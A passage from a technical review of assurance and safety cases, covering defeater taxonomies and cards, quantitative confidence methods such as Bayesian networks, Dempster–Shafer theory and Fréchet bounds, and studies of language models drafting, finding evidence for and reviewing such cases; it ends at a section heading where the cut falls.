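Assigning a defeater to a category still takes judgement. The taxonomy gives "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems" as an example of the gambler's fallacy. But that fallacy is the belief that past results change the odds of independent events, such as coin tosses. A hundred good flights are evidence of reliability, though far too little to show that accidents are very rare.

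The researchers tried the taxonomy on their own case for a system that authorises drone flights and left user studies for later. They also warn that fixed categories could make reviewers less creative.

The same group has since designed a form for recording each defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for good documentation. A card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, how the developers have responded, the limits of that response, and any remaining risk. The researchers present two full examples, one for a drone and one for a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more cards from seven systems.

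The drone card concerns a collision-avoidance system that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the system can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That could help with glare, but it would not stop the other causes the card lists, radar clutter and partly hidden aircraft. The card also reports that delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a two-second limit, which does not follow unless some other delay is added.

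A reader can notice these problems because the cause, the response and the numbers are on one page. But the form did not prevent them, and there is no evidence yet that teams who use the cards find more gaps than teams who do not. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out serious defeaters, or fill the record with minor ones, to make a case look stronger.

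### Can a search be complete?

All of these methods search only within the vocabulary people have supplied. If the word "battery" does not appear in the cart's case or in the rules, s(CASP) cannot report that the batteries might catch fire. Its completeness check likewise covers only the objects the authors have defined. If they never listed a fire assessment, the engine can confirm that every assessment is complete even though that one is missing.

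A simpler example from Murugesan and colleagues shows how much depends on what people enter. A father must decide whether Tim, a college student, is a safe driver. The case includes the claim that Tim has never had an accident, but one of his references mentions a minor one. The engine could detect the contradiction if somebody had recorded the accident as a property, but not if they had summarised the reference as "Tim drives well". The case also omits the condition of Tim's car. To find that gap, the engine would need a rule that a safe journey requires a safe car, and anyone who thought of that rule would already have found the gap.

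A catalogue can extend the vocabulary. Many of the examples in the 2025 taxonomy are about drone batteries, so the cart's makers might have thought of their own battery while reading it. Language models can also suggest defeaters, an approach *CoDefeater* (2024) tested in two case studies. But neither a longer list nor a better search shows that nothing is missing. The taxonomy has a subcategory for "unknown unknowns", but its example, "an unforeseen phenomenon" that confuses the drone's obstacle detector, reminds reviewers that such things exist without helping them find one.

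Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts, but argue that every safety case already stops at some point and that their method makes this point explicit so that others can review it. Greenwell and colleagues support this view in their definition of "arguing from ignorance", the fallacy of treating a lack of contrary evidence as proof. Under their definition, it is not a fallacy to cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found no contrary evidence. They do not define "sufficiently exhaustive", so someone still has to judge the search, which requires a record of it.

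The Swiss waste store shows what such a record should contain. Its case covers ten million years, and a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to consider. The reviewers found this case the most convincing of the three, but they wanted it to list some of the scenarios the panel had rejected and give the reasons. An outside geologist could then challenge a particular decision instead of trusting the panel.

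Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest that a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs to find only one strong defeater, so it has a reason to look where the developers did not.

A record is also useful after a search has failed. If the cart's battery catches fire, investigators can check whether the team considered battery fires. If the team dismissed them, investigators can examine the reason and look for other decisions that relied on it. If battery fires are not in the record, the problem lies in how the team searched, and other cases that used the same method may have the same gap.

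## Can the sufficiency of an argument be calculated?

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate whether the doubts left after a search for gaps are small enough to accept. People judge each piece of evidence, and a program combines their judgements into a figure for the top claim, such as 95% confidence that the cart is safe.

This figure measures belief in a claim, so it differs from any probability in the claim. G3 is the claim that the load falls no more than once in a million hours. An assessor who is 80% confident in G3 thinks there is one chance in five that the load falls more often than that.

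Numbers can prevent misunderstandings. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. But numbers can also hide doubts. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

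### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements in which arrows show which statements depend on which others. A person supplies a probability for each statement that depends on no others and, for every other statement, a table that gives its probability for each combination of true and false among the statements it depends on.

Suppose assessors are 90% confident in the cart's claim G2 and 80% confident in G3, and consider the two independent. With some invented figures for G1, the calculation is:

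| G2 | G3 | Chance of this case | Chance that G1 is true in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 72% | 95% | 68.4% |
| True | False | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |
| False | True | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| False | False | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 72.8% confidence in G1. The 95% in the top row allows for hazards that nobody listed, such as battery fires.

Each additional subclaim doubles the number of rows in the table, so a step with twenty subclaims would need more than a million. Some techniques use a formula to fill in the table. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes one by Hobbs and Lloyd. The assessor chooses whether the subclaims support the claim jointly or as alternatives, gives each subclaim a weight, and adds an allowance for doubts that the subclaims do not cover.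 For twenty subclaims, the assessor makes 22 decisions.

A network can also represent connected doubts. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team derives both a program and its test oracle from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle that should catch its errors are both more likely to be wrong. In their results, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the team starts testing only after judging the specification easy to test against.

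Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the inputs and that the comparison matters more than the values, but their results do not follow from the printed inputs. Their table gives an incorrect program with a faulty oracle a 30% chance of passing, while the results match a chance of about 86%. With 30%, the two results would be about 14% and 8%. The extra check still helps, but readers could not detect the error from the results alone.

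### Dempster–Shafer theory

A single probability cannot distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor might give a claim a probability of 50% because half the tests failed, or because nobody has run any tests. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing belief into three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty.

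Ayoub and colleagues applied the theory to a safety argument much like the cart's. They call the three parts sufficiency (S), insufficiency (I) and uncertainty (U). If the cart's makers add test results to the fault tree for G3, the figures from that example would give:

| Item | S | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Test results | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| G3, from both together | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

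The formula for combining two independent items of evidence is:

S = (S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂) ÷ (1 − S₁I₂ − I₁S₂)

The numerator adds up the cases in which at least one item supports the claim and the other does not contradict it, which gives 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. The denominator excludes the cases in which the items contradict each other, which leaves 1 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.81. The result is 0.66 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.815.

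The combined figure is higher than either item's figure, which is reasonable only if the items are independent. Suppose the cart's two clamps share a cable, but the fault tree treats the clamps as independent and the test rig gave each its own power supply. Both items miss the shared cable, yet the formula still raises sufficiency from 0.700 to 0.815. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments often violate the independence assumption.

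When a claim has several parts, such as one for each hazard, the technique takes a weighted average. If G2 has a sufficiency of 0.800, equal weights give the top claim (0.800 + 0.815) ÷ 2 = 0.807. People have to supply the figures for each piece of evidence, choose a formula for each step, and set the weights.

Researchers are still developing methods for calculating confidence in an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which expresses confidence in terms of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to systems in operation. In one example from *Towards a compositional semantics*, lowering confidence in an assumption also lowers confidence in the top claim, as it should. But one input labelled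 "full uncertainty" has a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0, which shows how easily people can confuse two quantities the method is meant to separate.

### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

In their 2016 review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the system or the evidence but kept the original formulas and weights as far as possible.

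They found implausible results for nine of the techniques, but this does not mean that the other three work. Two had no reproducible example, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

Their example for the technique by Ayoub and colleagues is an imaginary system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the design eliminates the first 20, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.800. The last hazard has the fault tree and test results described above, so its sufficiency is 0.815. The average is (20 × 0.800 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.801.

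Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. Graydon and Holloway lower its sufficiency to 0.050 and raise its insufficiency to 0.900. The average becomes:

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.765

The technique still rates the argument as acceptable despite the one bad proof, because the nineteen good ones keep sufficiency much higher than uncertainty, which is 0.096. In another variant, the operating record shows that hazard 21 happens far more often than its limit allows, but the top claim still scores 0.777.

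Graydon and Holloway then merge the first nineteen hazards into one broader hazard. The system and evidence are the same, but sufficiency drops from 0.765 to 0.079, and the technique now rejects the argument.

That drop is too large, however, because the published figure was calculated by dividing the sum of the three remaining values by 21, although only three hazards are left. The technique's formula gives (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) ÷ 3 = 0.555. Uncertainty is then 0.075, so the technique would probably still accept the argument. The corrected result supports the main criticism, because the way engineers divide up the hazards still changes the score considerably, but it does not show that the verdict changes from acceptance to rejection.

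Giving the merged hazard nineteen times the weight of each of the others would solve this part of the problem, because the average would again be 0.765. But the average would still hide the bad proof, and someone would have to choose the weights. The papers give no guidance on that beyond examples with equal weights.

### When distrust barely matters

A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues has a different fault. It calculates confidence that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is confidence that these are the only significant hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that input from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost sure that the hazard list was incomplete would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

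The cause is a small table inside the network, which Zhao and colleagues themselves called "very arbitrary". When the hazard list is incomplete, the table still gives an 80% chance that the premises are adequate if the missing information was obtainable, and 100% if it was not. A hazard that nobody could have found can still hurt people, though the table might be a fair way to judge whether the analysts were careless. With these entries and the other inputs from the example, confidence in safety cannot fall below 72%.

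The published inputs also list an 85% chance that the missing information was obtainable, but the published results fit a 20% chance. Using 85% would lower confidence to about 75%, which is still far too high for someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis.

Other techniques can be too pessimistic. One by Cyra and Górski multiplies confidence across hazards. In a case with twenty hazards, assessors were certain about four, had very high confidence in thirteen and had high confidence in three, yet the technique gave "very low confidence" in safety. It gave the same result when assessors were certain that nineteen hazards were under control but had almost no evidence about the twentieth, so they could not use the score to distinguish the two situations.

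A score can also be based on the wrong questions. Nair and colleagues use a questionnaire to assess a hazard log, and one question is whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence who work independently and have attended the right workshops. Their record is information on their competence, so the hazard log could get the highest score.

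### Sum of doubts and Fréchet bounds

Basic probability theory offers a more cautious calculation. If a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, confidence in the whole set must lie between two limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ confidence that every subclaim is true ≤ confidence in the weakest subclaim

Confidence that all the subclaims are true can be no higher than confidence in the least certain one, because the whole set cannot be more likely than any one of its members. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the doubts about the subclaims, or zero if that sum exceeds 1, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. This is the worst case, in which the subclaims never fail together, so their chances of failing add up.

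For the cart, with 90% confidence in G2 and 80% in G3, the doubts are 10% and 20%, so confidence that both are true lies between 70% and 80%, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, it is 72%, as in the network above. The calculation should also include the assumption that the hazard log is complete. An assessor who is 50% confident in that assumption can be at most 50% confident that all three hold.

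In the NASA example, if 0.050 is the assessors' confidence that hazard 20 is under control, they can be at most 5% confident that all 21 hazards are. Neither strong evidence about the other hazards nor merging them changes that limit. The result is also correct in Zhao and colleagues' example, where 0.1% confidence in the hazard list limits confidence in the whole set to 0.1%.

This caution makes the guarantee weak when a case has many subclaims. If a case has twenty subclaims and assessors are 99% confident in each, the doubts add up to 20%, so the calculation guarantees only 80% confidence overall. With a hundred such subclaims, the guarantee falls to zero. Even if the twenty subclaims are independent, the figure is only 82%. To guarantee 99% with twenty subclaims, the assessors would need an average of 99.95% confidence in each, and it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell 99%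 from 99.95% by judgement.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows the problem in practice. It includes the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect new attacks, revise its safety case and remove the system, and the study put confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole claim is zero. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives about 22%, which is exact if each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

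### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby previously used the sum of doubts, but no longer recommend it for general use. In a large case it always produces very low confidence in the top claim, and it takes little account of how the argument works. In their 2025 method, the formula depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. They illustrate this with three subclaims that have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

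| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may overlap in any way | 1 − sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything that the others cover | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each removes concerns independently of the others | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

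The same three judgements can therefore produce anything from 55% to 99.7% depending on which row a person chooses, and that choice may matter more than the evidence.

After choosing a formula, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, which records the conditions for the step to be valid. This can have the odd effect that adding evidence for a claim lowers confidence in it. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. But the assessors are only 90% sure that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, which reduces the result to about 90%, below the 95% from testing alone.

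Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average for separate hazards. With equal weights, the NASA example with the bad proof would score about 77%, almost the same as under the technique that Graydon and Holloway criticised. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody should calculate this number, because a claim with 5% confidence would fail the review of logic and defeaters that comes first in Assurance 2.0.

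This answers the counterexample, but it relies on the review rather than the calculation. It is less clear what happens to a moderately weak claim. If confidence in hazard 20 were 60% and a reviewer let it pass, the average would be 79%, barely below the 80% for a case with no weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to such claims, but they can do so only if someone looks at the figures for individual claims as well as the overall figure.

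The average can also overstate confidence that the cart is safe. Suppose assessors are completely sure that the cart's load will not fall, but only 50% sure that the cart will not hit anyone. The average, 75%, is their confidence that the cart will handle whichever hazard arises, if only one does and both are equally likely. But the cart will face both hazards over its working life, and confidence that it handles both is only 50%. An average can show how much of the concern the developers have removed, but the claim that every hazard is under control needs the stricter calculation of confidence that the cart handles them all.

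Bloomfield and Rushby call the example of merging hazards contrived. They argue that a case over hazards divides naturally, and that confidence in each part should change if someone divides it differently. Their reply is reasonable if assessors do adjust their figures, which an experiment could test.

The developers of one method for calculating confidence in an argument see the numbers as an addition to other reviews, useful for comparing two arguments or deciding where more evidence would help most. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that they attached little significance to the absolute values from their earlier method. That leaves little basis for a rule such as "accept the system if confidence is above 95%".

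### How much confidence would be enough?

Graydon and Holloway found that few of the papers explained how to turn a confidence figure into a decision. Without such a rule, a reader cannot tell whether 80% confidence is far too low or more than enough.

One possible rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe, combines confidence with the consequences of being wrong:

overall risk = (confidence × risk if the argument is right) + (doubt × risk if it is wrong)

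Suppose the cart injures someone once in a million hours if its safety argument is right, and once in a thousand hours if it is wrong. If we are 99% confident in the argument, we should expect about eleven injuries per million hours, ten of them from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 99.9% would reduce the total to about two. A slower cart that caused fewer injuries even when its argument was wrong would need less confidence. The risk if the argument is wrong is hard to estimate, because the argument may be wrong in a way that nobody has imagined.

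### Words instead of numbers

Certus, a method by Diemert and Weber, lets assessors use words. It has nine levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each word stands for a range with blurred edges, which mathematicians call a fuzzy set, so an assessor does not have to choose between 93% and 94%. People write a short rule for each step of the argument. For the cart, one might be:

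```
G1 is cases
    G2 is certain and G3 is certain -> certain,
    otherwise uncertain
```

Writing a separate rule for every combination of levels would take 81 rules for two subclaims and 729 for three. Certus therefore offers shortcuts, such as taking the lowest level among the subclaims or roughly the average. In a case with 21 hazards, the lowest level would reveal a bad proof but the average could hide it, so describing levels in words does not remove the need to choose the right rule. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) explains that Certus can also account for defeaters, missing evidence and measurements from a system in use.

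Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), from the Norwegian company DNV and two universities, prefer just three values: true, false and uncertain. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, they object that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. An 80% based on a thousand tests looks the same as an 80% based on a guess, and the difference in evidence is lost once a program combines the two with other numbers.

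In their method, an assessor may call a claim true or false only if the evidence clearly points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound. An assessor can also assume a claim if there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect when it stops being true and respond. Any other claim is uncertain. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain.

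Their example is software that finds cracks in photographs. Tests show that it finds as many cracks as experts examining the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the object up close, and nobody has shown otherwise. The claim that the software matches a close-up inspection is therefore uncertain, however good the test results are. In the NASA example, the bad proof would similarly prevent the top claim from being true.

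Hafver and colleagues think people should not accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. Developers can use this rule to see where more work is needed, but it moves the difficult judgement to the bottom of the argument, where someone still has to decide how much evidence makes knowledge "strong". Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real cases.

### What practitioners use, and how long a calculation takes

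Diemert and two colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. The most common methods were reviews by colleagues, arguing over defeaters, and checklists. The interviewees preferred these to calculations and named obstacles to using formal methods of assessing confidence: extra work, poor guidance, subjective inputs, results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. Some did not believe that a nuanced judgement could be reduced to a number. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these views are across the industry, but several of the objections match the problems Graydon and Holloway found.

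Diemert and Weber have estimated the extra work. They based the size of their model argument on six published cases, which had an average of 370 nodes. For an argument with 357 nodes, including 132 pieces of evidence, they estimate:

| Method | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 |

These figures are based on the assumption that software supplies sensible defaults, so assessors work out only one step in five in full. Without defaults, using Certus would take more than 10,000 decisions and 270 hours.

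Diemert and Weber assumed, without timing anyone, that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a step in the argument takes 30 seconds. They describe these timings as intuition. At five minutes each, judgements about the 132 pieces of evidence account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus, so the total depends mostly on that assumption. The Dempster–Shafer method takes about twice as long, mainly because it needs two judgements for each piece of evidence.

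Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone approved a document, but it is not enough to check whether a proof used the right premises. If each judgement took half an hour, the estimates would rise to between 68 and 136 hours. Assessors might have to do that reading anyway, in which case the calculation would add less time. Diemert and Weber say that accurate figures would require a study that timed people at work.

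### What would show that the numbers work?

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for techniques that assess confidence in an argument. The first is repeatability, meaning that several qualified people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, because a technique that always gave "medium confidence" would pass.

The best evidence on repeatability in Graydon and Holloway's review comes from Cyra and Górski, who asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments. When students assessed the same conclusion again, their answers typically differed from their earlier ones by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a verbal scale. The results of Cyra and Górski's technique differed from the students' answers by about as much. The reviewers found this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to tune the technique and to test it. Agreement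 with the students also would not show that the students were right. In another study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had only watched a presentation about it.

A technique should also give similar results for different but equally good arguments about the same system. Two competent engineers will divide up the hazards differently, and their choices should not determine whether a regulator accepts the system. Three of the twelve techniques failed a simple version of this test when Graydon and Holloway merged or split hazards. A fuller test would compare the scores of cases that several teams wrote separately for one system.

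Later work has tested other things. Bloomfield and Rushby worked through the NASA counterexamples on paper and explained why their method avoids them, but did not run an experiment with assessors. Diemert evaluated Certus through a case study and analyses of its stability, sensitivity, expressiveness and scalability, whereas most of the earlier papers offered only a single worked example. These analyses cannot replace a test of repeatability, because a method can process its inputs in a stable way even if two assessors would give it very different inputs.

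The last test is whether systems with high calculated confidence have fewer accidents than systems with low confidence. This is the most important test and the hardest to carry out, because safety cases are usually confidential and accidents are rare. If assessors gave 99% confidence to each of 200 systems and that figure were accurate, about two of the top claims would be false. Four or more would be false by chance about one time in seven, so finding four would be only weak evidence that the assessors had been overconfident. Researchers would also have to find the false claims, and a system can run for years without an accident even though its safety claim is false.

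## Can language models write and review assurance cases?

Most of the work on an assurance case is reading and writing. Someone has to draft the claims, find the documents that support them and think of reasons for doubt. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write new text in response to a request, or prompt. It can attempt all three tasks.

Researchers have tried using LLMs to draft arguments, find evidence in a company's documents, review finished cases, and produce new evidence in the form of proofs. LLMs have done best at proofs, largely because a program can check them, unlike written arguments, which need a careful reader.

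### Drafting arguments

*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) describes early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers first quizzed GPT-4 on the rules of GSN. They then had it generate 32 safety cases from prompts that varied in how much they explained about the system and about GSN, and compared the results with two cases written by people. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, rated GPT-4's cases as moderately accurate and very similar in meaning to the human ones.

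In a later study, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang (2025) wrote a safety case by hand, with 38 GSN elements, for one component of Baidu Apollo. Apollo is open-source software for self-driving cars, and the component predicts where other road users will go. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, to write a safety case for the same component. In one experiment, the prompt included a worked example from another system, an explanation of GSN, formal rules for writing it, information about Apollo and the argument template behind the manual case. In the other, the prompt was little more than a one-sentence request.

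They ran each experiment five times and measured how closely the results matched the manual case. These are the averages, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Measure | With background material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU (shared sequences of words) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity (closeness in meaning) | 0.82 | 0.21 |

The background material helped, but it included artifacts that the researchers had produced while writing the manual case. GPT-4o could therefore score well by copying them into the right places in the template. That could still save an engineer time, but the engineer has to produce the artifacts first, which in this study meant analysing the hazards and deriving the safety requirements.

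### Why similarity does not measure soundness

Two texts can be very similar even though one is right and the other is dangerously wrong. "The loaded cart stops within two metres" and "The loaded cart stops within three metres" share six of their seven words. If the control program orders a stop at two metres, the word that differs determines whether the cart can hit someone. Two sound cases can also look very different, for example if one engineer divides the argument by hazard and another by component.

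The human-written case may also be wrong. One requirement behind the manual Apollo case is that the component should predict an obstacle's future position with an average error of one millimetre (0.001 metres), which is hardly realistic for a pedestrian who may turn round at any moment. A generated case that copied this figure would score higher than one that replaced it with a realistic one.

Odu and colleagues also asked whether an LLM could outperform human experts at this task. Their measures could not show that it had, because an LLM could get a perfect score only by reproducing the experts' case.

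*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found similar problems across the field. Of the 14 works surveyed for NASA, eight studied how well the LLM performed, and six tested whether it could reproduce something people had written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered them. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification requires. Four works quizzed the model about notation, but manuals available online answer such questions. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had shown that LLMs were effective.

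The survey dates from May 2025, and today's models may well draft better cases than GPT-4 or GPT-4o. But a better model would not fix the problem with the measure. A study would have to ask people who know the system to look for errors in the generated case, ideally without telling them who or what wrote it.

### Do generated arguments hold together?

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined the links between claims as well as the claims' wording. They reused the 32 early GPT-4 cases and another 185 generated cases. The published data for these contained only the text of each element, so they had GPT-4o add the links. They then matched each generated element to a human-written one and compared the links. The early cases scored 0.18 and the later ones 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement.

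Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that LLMs reproduce the content of a human-written case more reliably than its structure. They matched 99% of the human-written elements to generated ones in the early set and 75% in the later set. However, their published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, so it would pair even unrelated elements if there were enough of them. On average, the early generated cases had more elements than the human-written ones, and the later cases had about 71% as many, so the formula could produce similar scores even if the content were unrelated. The average similarity of the wording was only 0.04 in the early set and 0.11 in the later set. The results are therefore weak evidence that the content matched. The scores for structure also depend partly on how well GPT-4o added the links.

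Other projects use the LLM for a narrower task. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to turn an existing safety analysis and system description into a file that software can display as a GSN diagram. *Trusta* (2023) presents a tool that combines LLMs with formal methods and lets people intervene while the tool builds the case.

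Easier drafting may also let engineers skip useful thinking. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle with them. Consistent with this, Rushby noticed a gap in the argument of Holloway's case while rewriting it in logic. An engineer who starts from a fluent draft might never have to think about how the parts connect. Graydon and Lehman similarly argue that the thinking is the hard part, and doubt that automating the typing would save much.

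### Finding evidence in a company's documents

An LLM that relies only on its training has no information about a company's private test reports. Retrieval-augmented generation supplies this information by searching the company's documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. In an "agentic" version, the model generates the search queries and can search again based on the results.

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, built such a system for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. They tested it on PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system with sensors and a camera. Its maker, Catalink, is a small company and has to assess the product's compliance itself. The system ran on local computers, so no confidential documents went to an outside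 service. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the company's documents into passages of 3,000 characters, each overlapping the next by 500, and indexes them by meaning.
2. The LLM, Qwen3-Coder-30B, receives one requirement from the Act and a short description of the product.
3. It writes a search query and reads the passages that come back. It can also restrict a search to certain words or file names.
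4. It refines its queries and repeats the search until it decides that it has enough information.
5. It writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, and records the source of each piece of evidence. Its instructions tell it to state any gaps openly and not to save anything without the user's approval.

The system generated 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) cited a source. The researchers consider the other 49 useful because they may reveal missing documentation. However, the search may also have missed documents that exist, so a person has to check.

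The 86% measures only traceability. If the same system cited a test plan to support the claim that the warehouse cart's scanner detects people in dark clothing, the plan would count as a cited source even if nobody had run the tests. The citations in the study also led back to only 42 different sources, and 20 of these had no file extension, which could make the right file harder to find.

### How well did the checks on the evidence work?

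Ikhwantri and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to check whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They built the training examples from the generated cases, pairing each piece of evidence with the claim it supported as an example of good support and with an unrelated claim as an example of no support.

They then tested BERT on an independent auditor's records, which covered three requirements it had not seen in training. It was 88% accurate, compared with 54% when they trained it on the few real audit records available. This is encouraging, but the test had only 24 pairs of statements, of which BERT got about 21 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

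BERT also learned from the training examples to distinguish relevant from irrelevant evidence. The harder problem in a real review is recognizing relevant evidence that is insufficient, such as a test plan without results.

An expert on the product, who was also one of the paper's authors, then reviewed a sample of decisions and the words that had most influenced them. In the setting where BERT's measured accuracy was 88%, the expert agreed with only 42% of its decisions, though the expert could also answer "unsure". The expert rated BERT's explanations in this setting 3.06 out of 5 on average.

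The expert was a co-author and might be biased, so the researchers had another LLM, Qwen2.5-32B, answer the same questions. Its answers differed sharply from the expert's, and the comparison could not settle which judge was right. The expert agreed with 42–50% of BERT's decisions and 17–25% of those made by a small Llama model that did the same job. Qwen agreed more often with Llama (33–39%) than with BERT (11–25%).

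### Reviewing finished cases

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents, so automated review would be useful. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

They first turned established review criteria into rules called predicates, then wrote prompts based on these rules. Each predicate covers a criterion, the problems that can arise and possible remedies. An ordinary program can already apply the simplest criteria, such as whether every goal has support. LLMs are more useful for criteria that depend on meaning, such as whether a claim is ambiguous.

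The study scored the reviews on how coherent, useful and informative they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to help the developers. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed.

A review can be coherent and informative and still miss the most dangerous flaw in a case. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in several cases, then count how many each reviewer finds and how many false alarms each raises. The test should include human reviewers, since those in Greenwell and colleagues' study also missed many flaws.

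Some tests in which LLMs suggest defeaters come closer to this. *CoDefeater* prompted a model for reasons to doubt a claim, and reported that it found both known defeaters and feasible new ones. Graydon and Lehman describe one experiment in which an LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors compared its suggestions with an existing list and marked each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The LLM completely identified more than half of the listed defeaters.

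This leaves out up to half of the known doubts, so such a list could add to a search by people but cannot replace it. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas a bad sentence in a drafted argument may stay in the case unnoticed. The benefit depends on what the engineers would have found anyway. Graydon and Lehman point out that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary failures that a hazard analysis should already cover. They suggest comparing LLMs with a simple checklist of common defeaters, which might work just as well.

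### Can software tell who wrote a case?

If reviewers knew that an LLM had written part of a case, they could read that part more carefully. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained several programs to distinguish human-written cases from generated ones by their text and structure. They report an F1 score of about 0.94, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because 61 of the 72 test cases were generated, so a program that always answered "generated" would score 0.92. Such a program would classify 61 cases correctly, while the best two programs classified 70 correctly.

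But the programs may have learned to recognise a case's format or subject rather than its author. All the generated cases were in GSN, while 39 of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection were about drones and came from a single source that used a different format. Ikhwantri and Marijan warn that a program might also be detecting traces of the prompt they used to add the links. A fairer test would compare human-written and generated cases about the same systems in the same format.

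### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

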